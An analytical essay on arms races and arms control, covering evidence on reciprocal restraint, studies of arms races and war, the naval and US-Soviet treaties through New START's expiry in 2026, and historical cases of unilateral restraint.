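If Brown was right, the Soviet reaction term was about zero and the grievance term was large. But a state that reacts to its rival will also build while the rival cuts, if it starts far enough behind. In the example above, a state with 5 units facing a rival with 20 adds arms at a rate of 15 units a year. If the rival cuts to 15, the state still adds arms, but at the slower rate of 12.5 units a year. Evidence that the Soviets kept building is therefore not enough to show that restraint had no effect, because one would also have to estimate how much they would have built without it.

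The interviews are also a weak test, because many of the officials had run or defended the programmes in question. Trachtenberg and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that American restraint reliably brings restraint in return. They quote a 1981 Pentagon history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping generalisation, which would include Brown's.

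### Do arms races lead to war?

The risk of holding back alone depends partly on how bad an arms race would be, and therefore on whether arms races tend to end in war.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, which gave a high result only if both were arming fast. Of the disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 82 per cent became wars, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Wallace drew lessons from this finding for the debate over the SALT II treaty.

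Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not replicate the result for 1816 to 1970. Wallace had divided the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war counted as many cases of an arms race ending in war. He had also counted pairs that clashed when a larger war was already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. His index could also be high when only one side was arming quickly. With these cases recoded, the difference between disputes with an arms race and other disputes was small enough to be due to chance.

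Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, ran the test with both Wallace's and Diehl's measures of an arms race and with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and significant each time, and it held when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. She also found that many of the races that both men had coded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. The last row of the table comes from a newer dataset of confrontations between strategic rivals, in which war means at least 1,000 deaths.

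| | Disputes | Wars after a race | Wars without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure of a race | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's figures are closer to Sample's than the argument between them suggests. He had only 13 arms races, and with four times as many disputes in the same proportions, his result would have been statistically significant too. Wallace's 82 per cent is the outlier. The newer data also count each pair of countries separately, so a large war still appears many times, and their measure of a build-up is provisional.

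Arms races are followed by war about a fifth to a quarter of the time, two to three times as often as disputes without a race. That doesn't mean the races caused the wars, because states arm against countries they expect to fight. Gray argued in 1974 that a race that ends in war may show only that the competitors were wise to arm. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl called for tests that could tell whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. One approach, used in the newer data, is to compare races only with disputes between long-standing rivals, but even among rivals the most hostile pairs may be the ones that arm.

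Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, thinks that arming itself contributes to war, because leaders who believe that strength keeps the peace interpret a dispute differently when both sides are building up. Most of the evidence comes from major powers, so she set out to cover other states in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002). Later findings suggest that nuclear weapons may weaken the link between buildups and war.

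Researchers who code arms races still disagree about what counts as one. The naval race between Britain and Germany counts as peaceful if it ended in 1912, as Samuel Huntington held, and as a race that ended in war if it lasted until 1914. Nioutsikos, in the journal *All Azimuth*, believes the debate has reached a stalemate. He proposes to work out what each pair of states normally spent in each period of its rivalry, identify the build-ups above that level, and have historians examine the motives behind each one.

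### Do treaties change behaviour?

States that join arms treaties usually keep them, but they may have joined because they had no wish to do what the treaty forbids, a problem statisticians call selection. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are tempted by nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 will try to build them with or without a treaty. If the other 80 states sign, along with four tempted ones, then two of the 84 members try to build the weapons and eight of the 16 outsiders do. The treaty seems to have cut attempts from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, though it had no effect on any state's behaviour.

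Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, followed all 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with more reason or more means to build nuclear weapons, such as a history of armed conflict or nuclear-related resources, were less likely to ratify the treaties creating these zones.

To remove selection, a study has to compare similar states. In the imaginary example, half of the tempted states try to build the weapons whether they are members or not, so a comparison within that group shows that the treaty had no effect. With real governments, it is hard to tell which are tempted. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) addressed this problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty by using the other treaties that states had joined to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. When they compared members with similar non-members, the members were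 still less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on a list of 13 quantitative studies, which reach different answers, and examines whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so there are few non-members to compare with members, and those few are unusual. A state's record of signing other treaties also doesn't necessarily reveal a secret plan to build a bomb. Iraq was a member while it hid much of its nuclear programme.

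CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. It gives two reasons, taken from Fuhrmann and Lupu, why the treaty might work. The treaty assures members by telling them what the others are doing, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and it strengthens domestic opponents of a weapons programme.

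Researchers have had the same dispute over a treaty unrelated to weapons. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments generally kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference between these governments and others came from which governments had signed. According to *New View on Treaty Effects*, critics then objected that von Stein's method rested on strong assumptions, and found that treaties both screen out unwilling governments and constrain those that join.

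James Morrow (2007) studied how well states obeyed the laws of war, such as the rules on prisoners and poison gas, in the twentieth century's interstate wars. For each set of rules, he compared each side's conduct with its enemy's. The two sides' conduct tended to match, and it matched most closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Selection alone does not easily explain this, because if states ratified only when they would have behaved well anyway, their conduct should have depended less on the enemy's. Democracies also behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, but ratification alone made little difference to how dictatorships behaved.

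Some of the matching between the two sides' conduct may come from the war itself, since a bitter war makes both sides cruel. But Morrow's result suggests that the treaties hold largely because each side can answer a breach in kind, and that signing makes it clearer what counts as a breach. States obeyed the rules on poison gas, which a government controls, better than those on prisoners and civilians, whom any soldier can mistreat against orders. The other side is more likely to mistake that kind of abuse for government policy.

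## Negotiated arms limits and how they ended

Governments have limited their main weapons by agreement for two long periods. The naval powers did so between the world wars, and Washington and Moscow did so from 1972 until February 2026. The agreements are few and their texts are public, so we can compare what each one limited, how many parties it had, how they checked on each other, what they could do about a breach, and why it ended.

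### The battleship holiday

The five powers that signed the Washington naval treaty in February 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names the 70 ships they could keep: 22 British, 18 American, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, even unfinished ones, though the Americans could complete two and the British could build two new ones. Replacement ships could total no more than 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

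According to the extracts on HistoryCentral, they also agreed not to lay down any more capital ships until ten years after the conference opened on 12 November 1921. The only exceptions were the two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.

Battleships are so hard to hide that governments could check their rivals' fleets against the list without inspectors. The rules for scrapping made the cuts hard to reverse. Within six months, a navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and either its engines or its armour. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

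The holiday held among the three largest navies. Britain built its two ships and then laid down no battleship until 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The United States and Japan began new ones later that year. All three governments gave up ships they had already started to build, which suggests that the treaty did more than commit them to what they would have done anyway. It helped that the British Treasury and the American Congress both wanted to spend less on the fleet.

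The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty capped other warships at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could have, and within a few years all five navies were building cruisers of about the maximum size. The Geneva conference of 1927, which France and Italy declined to attend, tried to limit their numbers but broke down because Britain wanted many cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. Verification was not the obstacle, since cruisers are nearly as easy to count as battleships.

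In London in 1930, the five powers extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. The text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also required Britain to give up five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. That left 15 British, 15 American and nine Japanese, a ratio of 5:5:3. Each of the three could keep one of its surplus ships, partly disarmed, for training. Japan kept the *Hiei* and rebuilt it as a battleship when the treaties lapsed. Each signatory also had to notify the others within a month of laying down a smaller warship and give its dimensions, displacement and largest gun.

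Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. The three therefore added an escape clause. If building by an outsider endangered one of them, that government could notify the others and exceed its totals, and the others could then increase theirs in proportion. The clause made signing safer, because no government had to choose between the treaty and its own defence. But an Italian cruiser could now prompt a French one, which could raise the limits for Britain, the United States and Japan.

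Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation in 1921, thought the lower ratio was worth accepting. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. The admirals who prevailed after his death wanted equality. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was ending the treaty. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand required all parties to confer within a year of such notice, so they met in London in December 1935. The Americans and British refused Japan an equal limit, and its delegates walked out in January 1936.

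Japan's withdrawal was legal and gave its rivals two years' warning, but they did not know how large its new ships would be. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty, which limited the size of ships but not their number. It too had escape clauses. In 1938 the three asked Japan about its new battleships, got no answer, and raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The *Yamato*, which Japan was then building, displaced more than 60,000 tons.

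A ship's weight was easier to hide than the ship itself. Japan's large cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons, and Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at more than 40,000. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Texas National Security Review, 2018), both countries cheated to gain an advantage over rivals who mostly kept to the limits.

### What satellites could count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against such missiles to two sites, and later to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance or to hide weapons from them, and they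 set up a joint commission to hear complaints.

The 1972 SALT I agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviets and about 1,050 for the Americans. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count the way they could count silos. The Americans were already putting several warheads on a single missile, and the Soviets soon did the same. Each side added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without needing many more launchers.

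The Interim Agreement expired in 1977. Its successor, SALT II, never took effect because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Senate refused to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments said they would respect the limits anyway, and they largely did until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help direct a missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and later dismantled it. The United States had complained for six years without leaving the treaty. It could wait because one radar without a network of interceptors posed little danger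 and was far from a breakout.

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Moscow had said that an American withdrawal would justify its leaving START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range forces. But Russia stayed in START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and negotiated a further treaty, SORT. It did renounce START II, which had never taken effect. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new long-range weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. A study of only the first few years after the withdrawal would have found little Russian reaction.

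### A breach that nobody could settle

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding one banned missile is enough to prove a breach. By 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846, with inspectors watching. The right to inspect ended in 2001.

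In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and later said that the missile, the 9M729, could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. It also complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The parties had no inspectors or judge to settle the dispute. Models of repeated games assume that a breach eventually becomes clear to everyone, but the two sides argued for five years without agreeing on the facts. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Another motive for leaving was that the treaty did not bind China.

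### New START with inspectors and without

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers, including empty ones, so that neither could keep a large reserve with which to quickly exceed the limits. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START instead counted the actual warheads on missiles, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20.

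The United States and Russia exchanged lists showing how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like. Covering them was one answer to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may endanger the other. The treaty also forbade converting missile-defence silos to hold long-range missiles, so the Russians had no need to look inside the American ones.

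Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Suppose all ten took place at missile and submarine bases, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile each time. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, they would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile within a year, and 88 per cent within two. If it had overloaded only one in fifty, the chance in a year would have been 18 per cent. But out of 500 missiles that would be only ten, and a few extra warheads on each would hardly matter beside the 1,550 allowed.

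Both sides agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspections never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records that Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023. Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks. In response, the United States stopped sending its own data. New START went almost six years without an inspection and three without full data, yet the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024.

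This is encouraging evidence that restraint can continue after inspections end, but it covers only a short time. Both countries had also designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The evidence would be stronger if one of the governments had wanted more warheads.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty had already used its only extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

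### Washington, Moscow and Beijing since February 2026

Neither side immediately announced a build-up. Six days after New START expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part and said that the two larger powers should cut first.

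The United States and Russia could both add warheads quickly to missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers in days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and more slowly double the 400 on its land-based missiles. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries loaded as many as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. A state that learned of the other's decision late could still follow within weeks or months, which limits the advantage of going first.

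In August, Pentagon officials previewed a new nuclear strategy that puts more emphasis on limited, regional use. The strategy may give less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be fired, which takes more U.S. weapons as the enemy adds its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this could remove a reason to expand the long-range force but make the United States readier to threaten nuclear use in a regional war. Others wanted a larger force. In late October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) still argued that the administration would be right to upload warheads, which suggests that it had not yet done so on a large scale.

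Diplomats made little progress. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on replacing New START should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In October, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York but published nothing about the meeting. American officials were also talking quietly to China about its build-up and about their charge that it had set off a ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, repeated the charge that month and argued that nobody can verify a ban on explosions of any size.

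Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders repeated what Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one, and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits or timetable. Putin said the statement would not force anybody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

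That day, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 of his, which he said would be hard for him. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. China may have become more flexible, or the speech may only have been short. Negotiations on limits had still not begun by early December. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the Americans and Russians work on a successor to New START.

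### What a third large arsenal changes

According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2035. Two rivals can agree to equal limits, but equality does not work for three if two of them each fear that the other two will combine. Suppose the United States, with a weapons, and Russia, with b, each insist on having at least as many as the other two countries together, and China has c. Then a must be at least b + c, and b must be at least a + c. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c, so China could have none. With Russia at 1,550 and China at 1,000, the United States would want at least 2,550, and Russia would then want at least 3,550.

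The difficulty disappears if each state needs only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. A force that can retaliate against one enemy may not have to double in size when there are two. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to this view in August when he said that nobody would be in a position to "absolutely dominate". But a government that wants to be able to destroy its enemies' weapons first has to add to its own whenever either rival builds more.

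China's arsenal also affects restraint between the United States and Russia. Russia has promised to keep to the old limits only while America does, and if America exceeded them, it would do so largely because of China. If America deployed more warheads to offset Chinese missiles, Russia's promise would no longer hold, even though neither country had changed its mind about the other. The naval powers faced the same problem in 1930, when they wrote an escape clause to allow for French and Italian shipbuilding. In Zagare's model, a third state that refuses to hold back leaves the other two in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

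Verification is harder too. The Federation of American Scientists thinks none of the three is likely to admit another's inspectors soon. One Federation author has proposed that governments use satellites, including commercial ones, to check each other's launchers and bombers. This would reveal less than inspections do, but it has the same weakness as the 1972 freeze, because satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

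### Limits as a way to compete

*The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out three reasons for limiting arms, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms makers and the military want disarmament, those who blame weapons that favour striking first want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want limits that give peaceful states an advantage. A government can get that advantage by imposing stricter limits on its rival, or by agreeing to equal limits on a weapon that suits the rival better. According to the article, the Nixon administration served all three purposes at once in negotiating the ABM Treaty.

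The Washington treaty held Japan to three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, but in return Japan got limits on fortifying Pacific bases. These covered the Philippines and Guam, and without better bases there the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. Britain had to leave Hong Kong as it was but could still build a large naval base at Singapore, because the ban on new fortifications applied only east of the 110th meridian. All three countries could think they had come out ahead because they valued different parts of the deal.

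The treaties between Washington and Moscow show a similar pattern. In 1972 the Soviets got more launchers, while the Americans kept their lead in warheads per missile. The INF Treaty set a limit of zero for both sides, but the Soviets had more than twice as many missiles to destroy, and the United States kept its missiles at sea and on aircraft. New START's equal ceilings fit this pattern least well, but the treaty left out short-range weapons, and this February an American official called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage".

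Almost any treaty can be seen in hindsight to have helped somebody, so these examples don't prove that governments signed for that reason. Katō's reasoning is better evidence because he gave it at the time, and so are the demands that governments now make before talks begin. The United States wants to limit Russia's short-range weapons and China's build-up, Russia wants limits to cover the British and French arsenals, and China wants the two larger powers to cut first. Each is asking for limits that would fall most heavily on its rivals.

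Rivals who seek an advantage can still reach a bargain, but it is less likely to last. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty when its admirals no longer thought that limits on American and British bases in the Pacific were worth accepting a lower ratio of warships. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted missile defences of its own more than it wanted to limit Russia's, and the INF Treaty became less useful to it as China, which the treaty did not bind, built more missiles. Rivals cheated under several of these treaties, but only the INF Treaty ended over an accusation of cheating. The others expired or ended because one party decided it could do better without them.

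| Agreement | Limits | Checking | Answer to a breach | Parties | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Tonnage and guns of battleships and aircraft carriers; size of other warships; Pacific bases | A list of named ships, and ordinary observation | No set penalty; two years' notice to leave | 5 | Japan gave notice in 1934; expired at the end of 1936 |
| London, 1930 | Longer battleship holiday; totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Notice of each new ship | Escape clause in case outsiders built more | 5, but 3 for the totals | Expired at the end of 1936 |
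| London, 1936 | Size of ships but not their number | Exchange of building plans | Escape clauses | 3 at signing | War in 1939 |
| SALT Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Joint commission; right to withdraw | 2 | Expired in 1977; largely respected until 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | Joint commission; right to withdraw | 2 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
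| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Complaints, then withdrawal | 2 at signing | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers | Inspectors until 2020, data until 2023, and satellites | Each side suspended its own reporting | 2 | Expired in February 2026 |

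## When one side held back first

The naval and nuclear treaties bound all their parties at once. Sometimes a government has instead given something up first and waited to see what its rival would do. These episodes are the most direct evidence about unilateral restraint outside the laboratory, but they are hard to interpret. A government usually has several reasons for holding back, its rival has several reasons for what it does next, and some steps that look like restraint involve no sacrifice.

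### Britain's battleships, 1906–08

In 1905 Britain's outgoing Conservative government planned to start four large armoured ships every year. The Liberals took office that December wanting to spend less on arms, and in July 1906 they cut the year's ships to three. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, hoped to set an example for the peace conference due to open at The Hague in 1907. That year the government asked for two ships, plus a third if the conference failed to agree on limiting arms. The conference reached no such agreement, and Britain built the third. In 1908 the government asked for two.

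Britain could easily reverse the cut because it had the world's largest shipbuilding industry. It had also finished HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, before Germany started its first ship of the same kind.

Chancellor Bülow told the Reichstag in April 1907 that Germany would not discuss arms limits at The Hague. Many Germans thought the British proposal was a trick, since a freeze so soon after the *Dreadnought* would have preserved Britain's lead. In the spring of 1908 the Reichstag shortened the official life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so old ships would be replaced sooner. Germany's programme that year had four large ships, twice as many as Britain's.

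It is hard to say whether the British cut encouraged this. The Reichstag had voted for bigger ships and six more large cruisers in June 1906, a month before the Liberals cut anything. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted the fleet's size fixed by law so that later parliaments could not shrink it. He was therefore unlikely to answer a British cut with one of his own. He was counting on Britain to tire of the expense, and at most the Liberals may have made him more hopeful that it would.

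In 1909 a panic over German shipbuilding pushed the British government into ordering eight ships in one year. That brought the total since 1906 to 16, the same number the Conservative plan would have produced by then. Britain had saved some money for three years and was still comfortably ahead when war came in 1914. Germany did not hold back in return and the race went on, but Britain lost very little by holding back.

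### Three halts to nuclear testing

Nuclear tests allow a better comparison, because the same two rivals tried much the same step three times.

The Soviet Union held back first. In March 1958 it announced that it would stop nuclear testing, just after finishing a large series of tests and just before the United States was due to begin one. The Americans went ahead with theirs, and the Soviets started again in September. President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to stop for a year from 31 October if talks on a treaty began. The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, and then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped, under separate declarations rather than a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

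On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It set off more than 50 weapons in about two months, including a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest ever exploded. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while the talks continued. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but took until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere.

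The Soviets announced the breach themselves, so there was no detection lag, but they still had a head start because the United States had let its preparations lapse. The head start was worth little because the United States had almost ten times as many warheads. While the Soviet tests were still going on, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that even after a surprise attack, America could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in attacking first. The Americans' main loss was their trust in informal promises, and Kennedy's military advisers later insisted on staying ready to resume testing.

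On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming the Voice of America. Khrushchev had turned down a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1961, but on 2 July he said he would accept one. Negotiators finished a treaty by 25 July that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

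The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) called this *The Kennedy Experiment* and treated it as a rough trial of the approach Osgood had recommended. He pointed to a series of exchanges over the following months. For example, the Soviets stopped objecting to UN observers in Yemen, and the Americans stopped objecting to full standing for Hungary's UN delegation. The two governments also set up a direct line between their capitals, and Kennedy approved a sale of wheat. The thaw slowed that autumn, and Kennedy was killed in November. Etzioni concluded that small gestures had reduced tension and made real negotiation possible.

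There are good reasons to discount some of this. On 8 June, two days before the speech, Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators in Moscow, so Kennedy's halt cannot explain why the talks took place. Khrushchev also had his own reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both men, and the Soviet quarrel with China, which was working on a bomb and opposed the treaty, had become open. The halt also gave up little, since both countries had finished large series of tests in late 1962 and the United States could have resumed at any time.

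The treaty also banned only the tests that could be detected from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to verify, because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections each would allow to tell explosions from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Together they went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. Kennedy got a cleaner atmosphere and a better relationship with the Soviets, which were worth having, but the arms race went on much as before.

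Mikhail Gorbachev began the third halt on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when he stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, until it had lasted a year and a half. The Reagan administration pointed out that the Soviets had just completed a busy round of testing, and said that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States carried out about two dozen tests during the halt. Gorbachev warned that he would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test came on 3 February, and the Soviets resumed on 26 February.

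This looks like deadlock, because the White House did not want a ban and reassurance would not have produced one. The halt had more effect outside the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviets kept to the same limit, but it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in October. That summer Soviet officials also let scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This undercut the old argument that Moscow would never allow monitoring on Soviet soil.

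Trachtenberg and colleagues give nuclear testing as the plainest example of American restraint that Moscow did not match. The United States stopped all tests with any nuclear yield, and they say Russia did not. In 1985–87 the Soviet Union stopped testing and the United States did not, so a Soviet general could have made the same complaint about Washington. He could have added that Moscow lost nothing by waiting, since a country with tens of thousands of warheads can go a year and a half without testing. Both complaints are about a rival that did not follow, and neither shows that the side that held back fell behind.

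### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would stop making them, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He extended the policy to toxins in February 1970. Unlike a pause in testing, the decision was hard to undo. Workers had destroyed the stocks by 1973, and much of the main laboratory site, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre. The knowledge survived, but rebuilding an arsenal would have taken years.

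The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, much of it hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the work only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

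This is the worst case on record of a rival failing to follow. But the Soviets may not simply have seen restraint and exploited it, because some Soviet officials seem not to have believed that the Americans had stopped, and the Americans contributed to their doubt. During the Cold War, American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret American weapons work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that this included a story that the biological programme was continuing in secret. If he is right, American intelligence was undermining the reassurance that another part of the government was offering.

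Nobody has shown that giving up germ weapons hurt the United States militarily. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were slow and unpredictable, that no commander would want to depend on them, and that an American programme mostly taught poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could already answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire in cruder words. In terms of the payoff tables, the United States was hardly worse off if only the other side had germ weapons than if both did, and an American germ arsenal would not have protected anyone from the Soviet one.

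A better argument that giving up germ weapons hurt the United States concerns defence. Soviet scientists worked on smallpox as a weapon in the years after American doctors stopped routinely vaccinating children against it, in 1972. A government that had suspected this would have kept more vaccine and spent more on detecting outbreaks. But that weakness came from believing a treaty that nobody could check, and the United States could have given up its own germ weapons while remaining suspicious.

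### The autumn of 1991

Gorbachev had more success with troop cuts. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe within two years, whatever the West did. This was a far more convincing signal of his aims than his earlier halt to nuclear tests, because it made it harder for the Soviet army to invade West Germany.

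The largest unilateral nuclear cuts came three years later. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup against Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, more than 2,000 of them deployed overseas. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush asked Gorbachev to respond but did not make the cuts conditional on a response. Eight days later Gorbachev announced very similar cuts, along with a one-year halt to testing. Yeltsin added more in January 1992.

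Both governments quickly did most of what they had announced. The United States had brought its ground-launched weapons home by mid-1992. Russia moved thousands of short-range warheads out of the other Soviet republics by about the same time, though how many it then destroyed is uncertain, and American officials later complained that it had not finished the job. A negotiated treaty on these weapons would have taken years, because the two sides would have had to agree on definitions, counting rules and inspections. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after the announcements.

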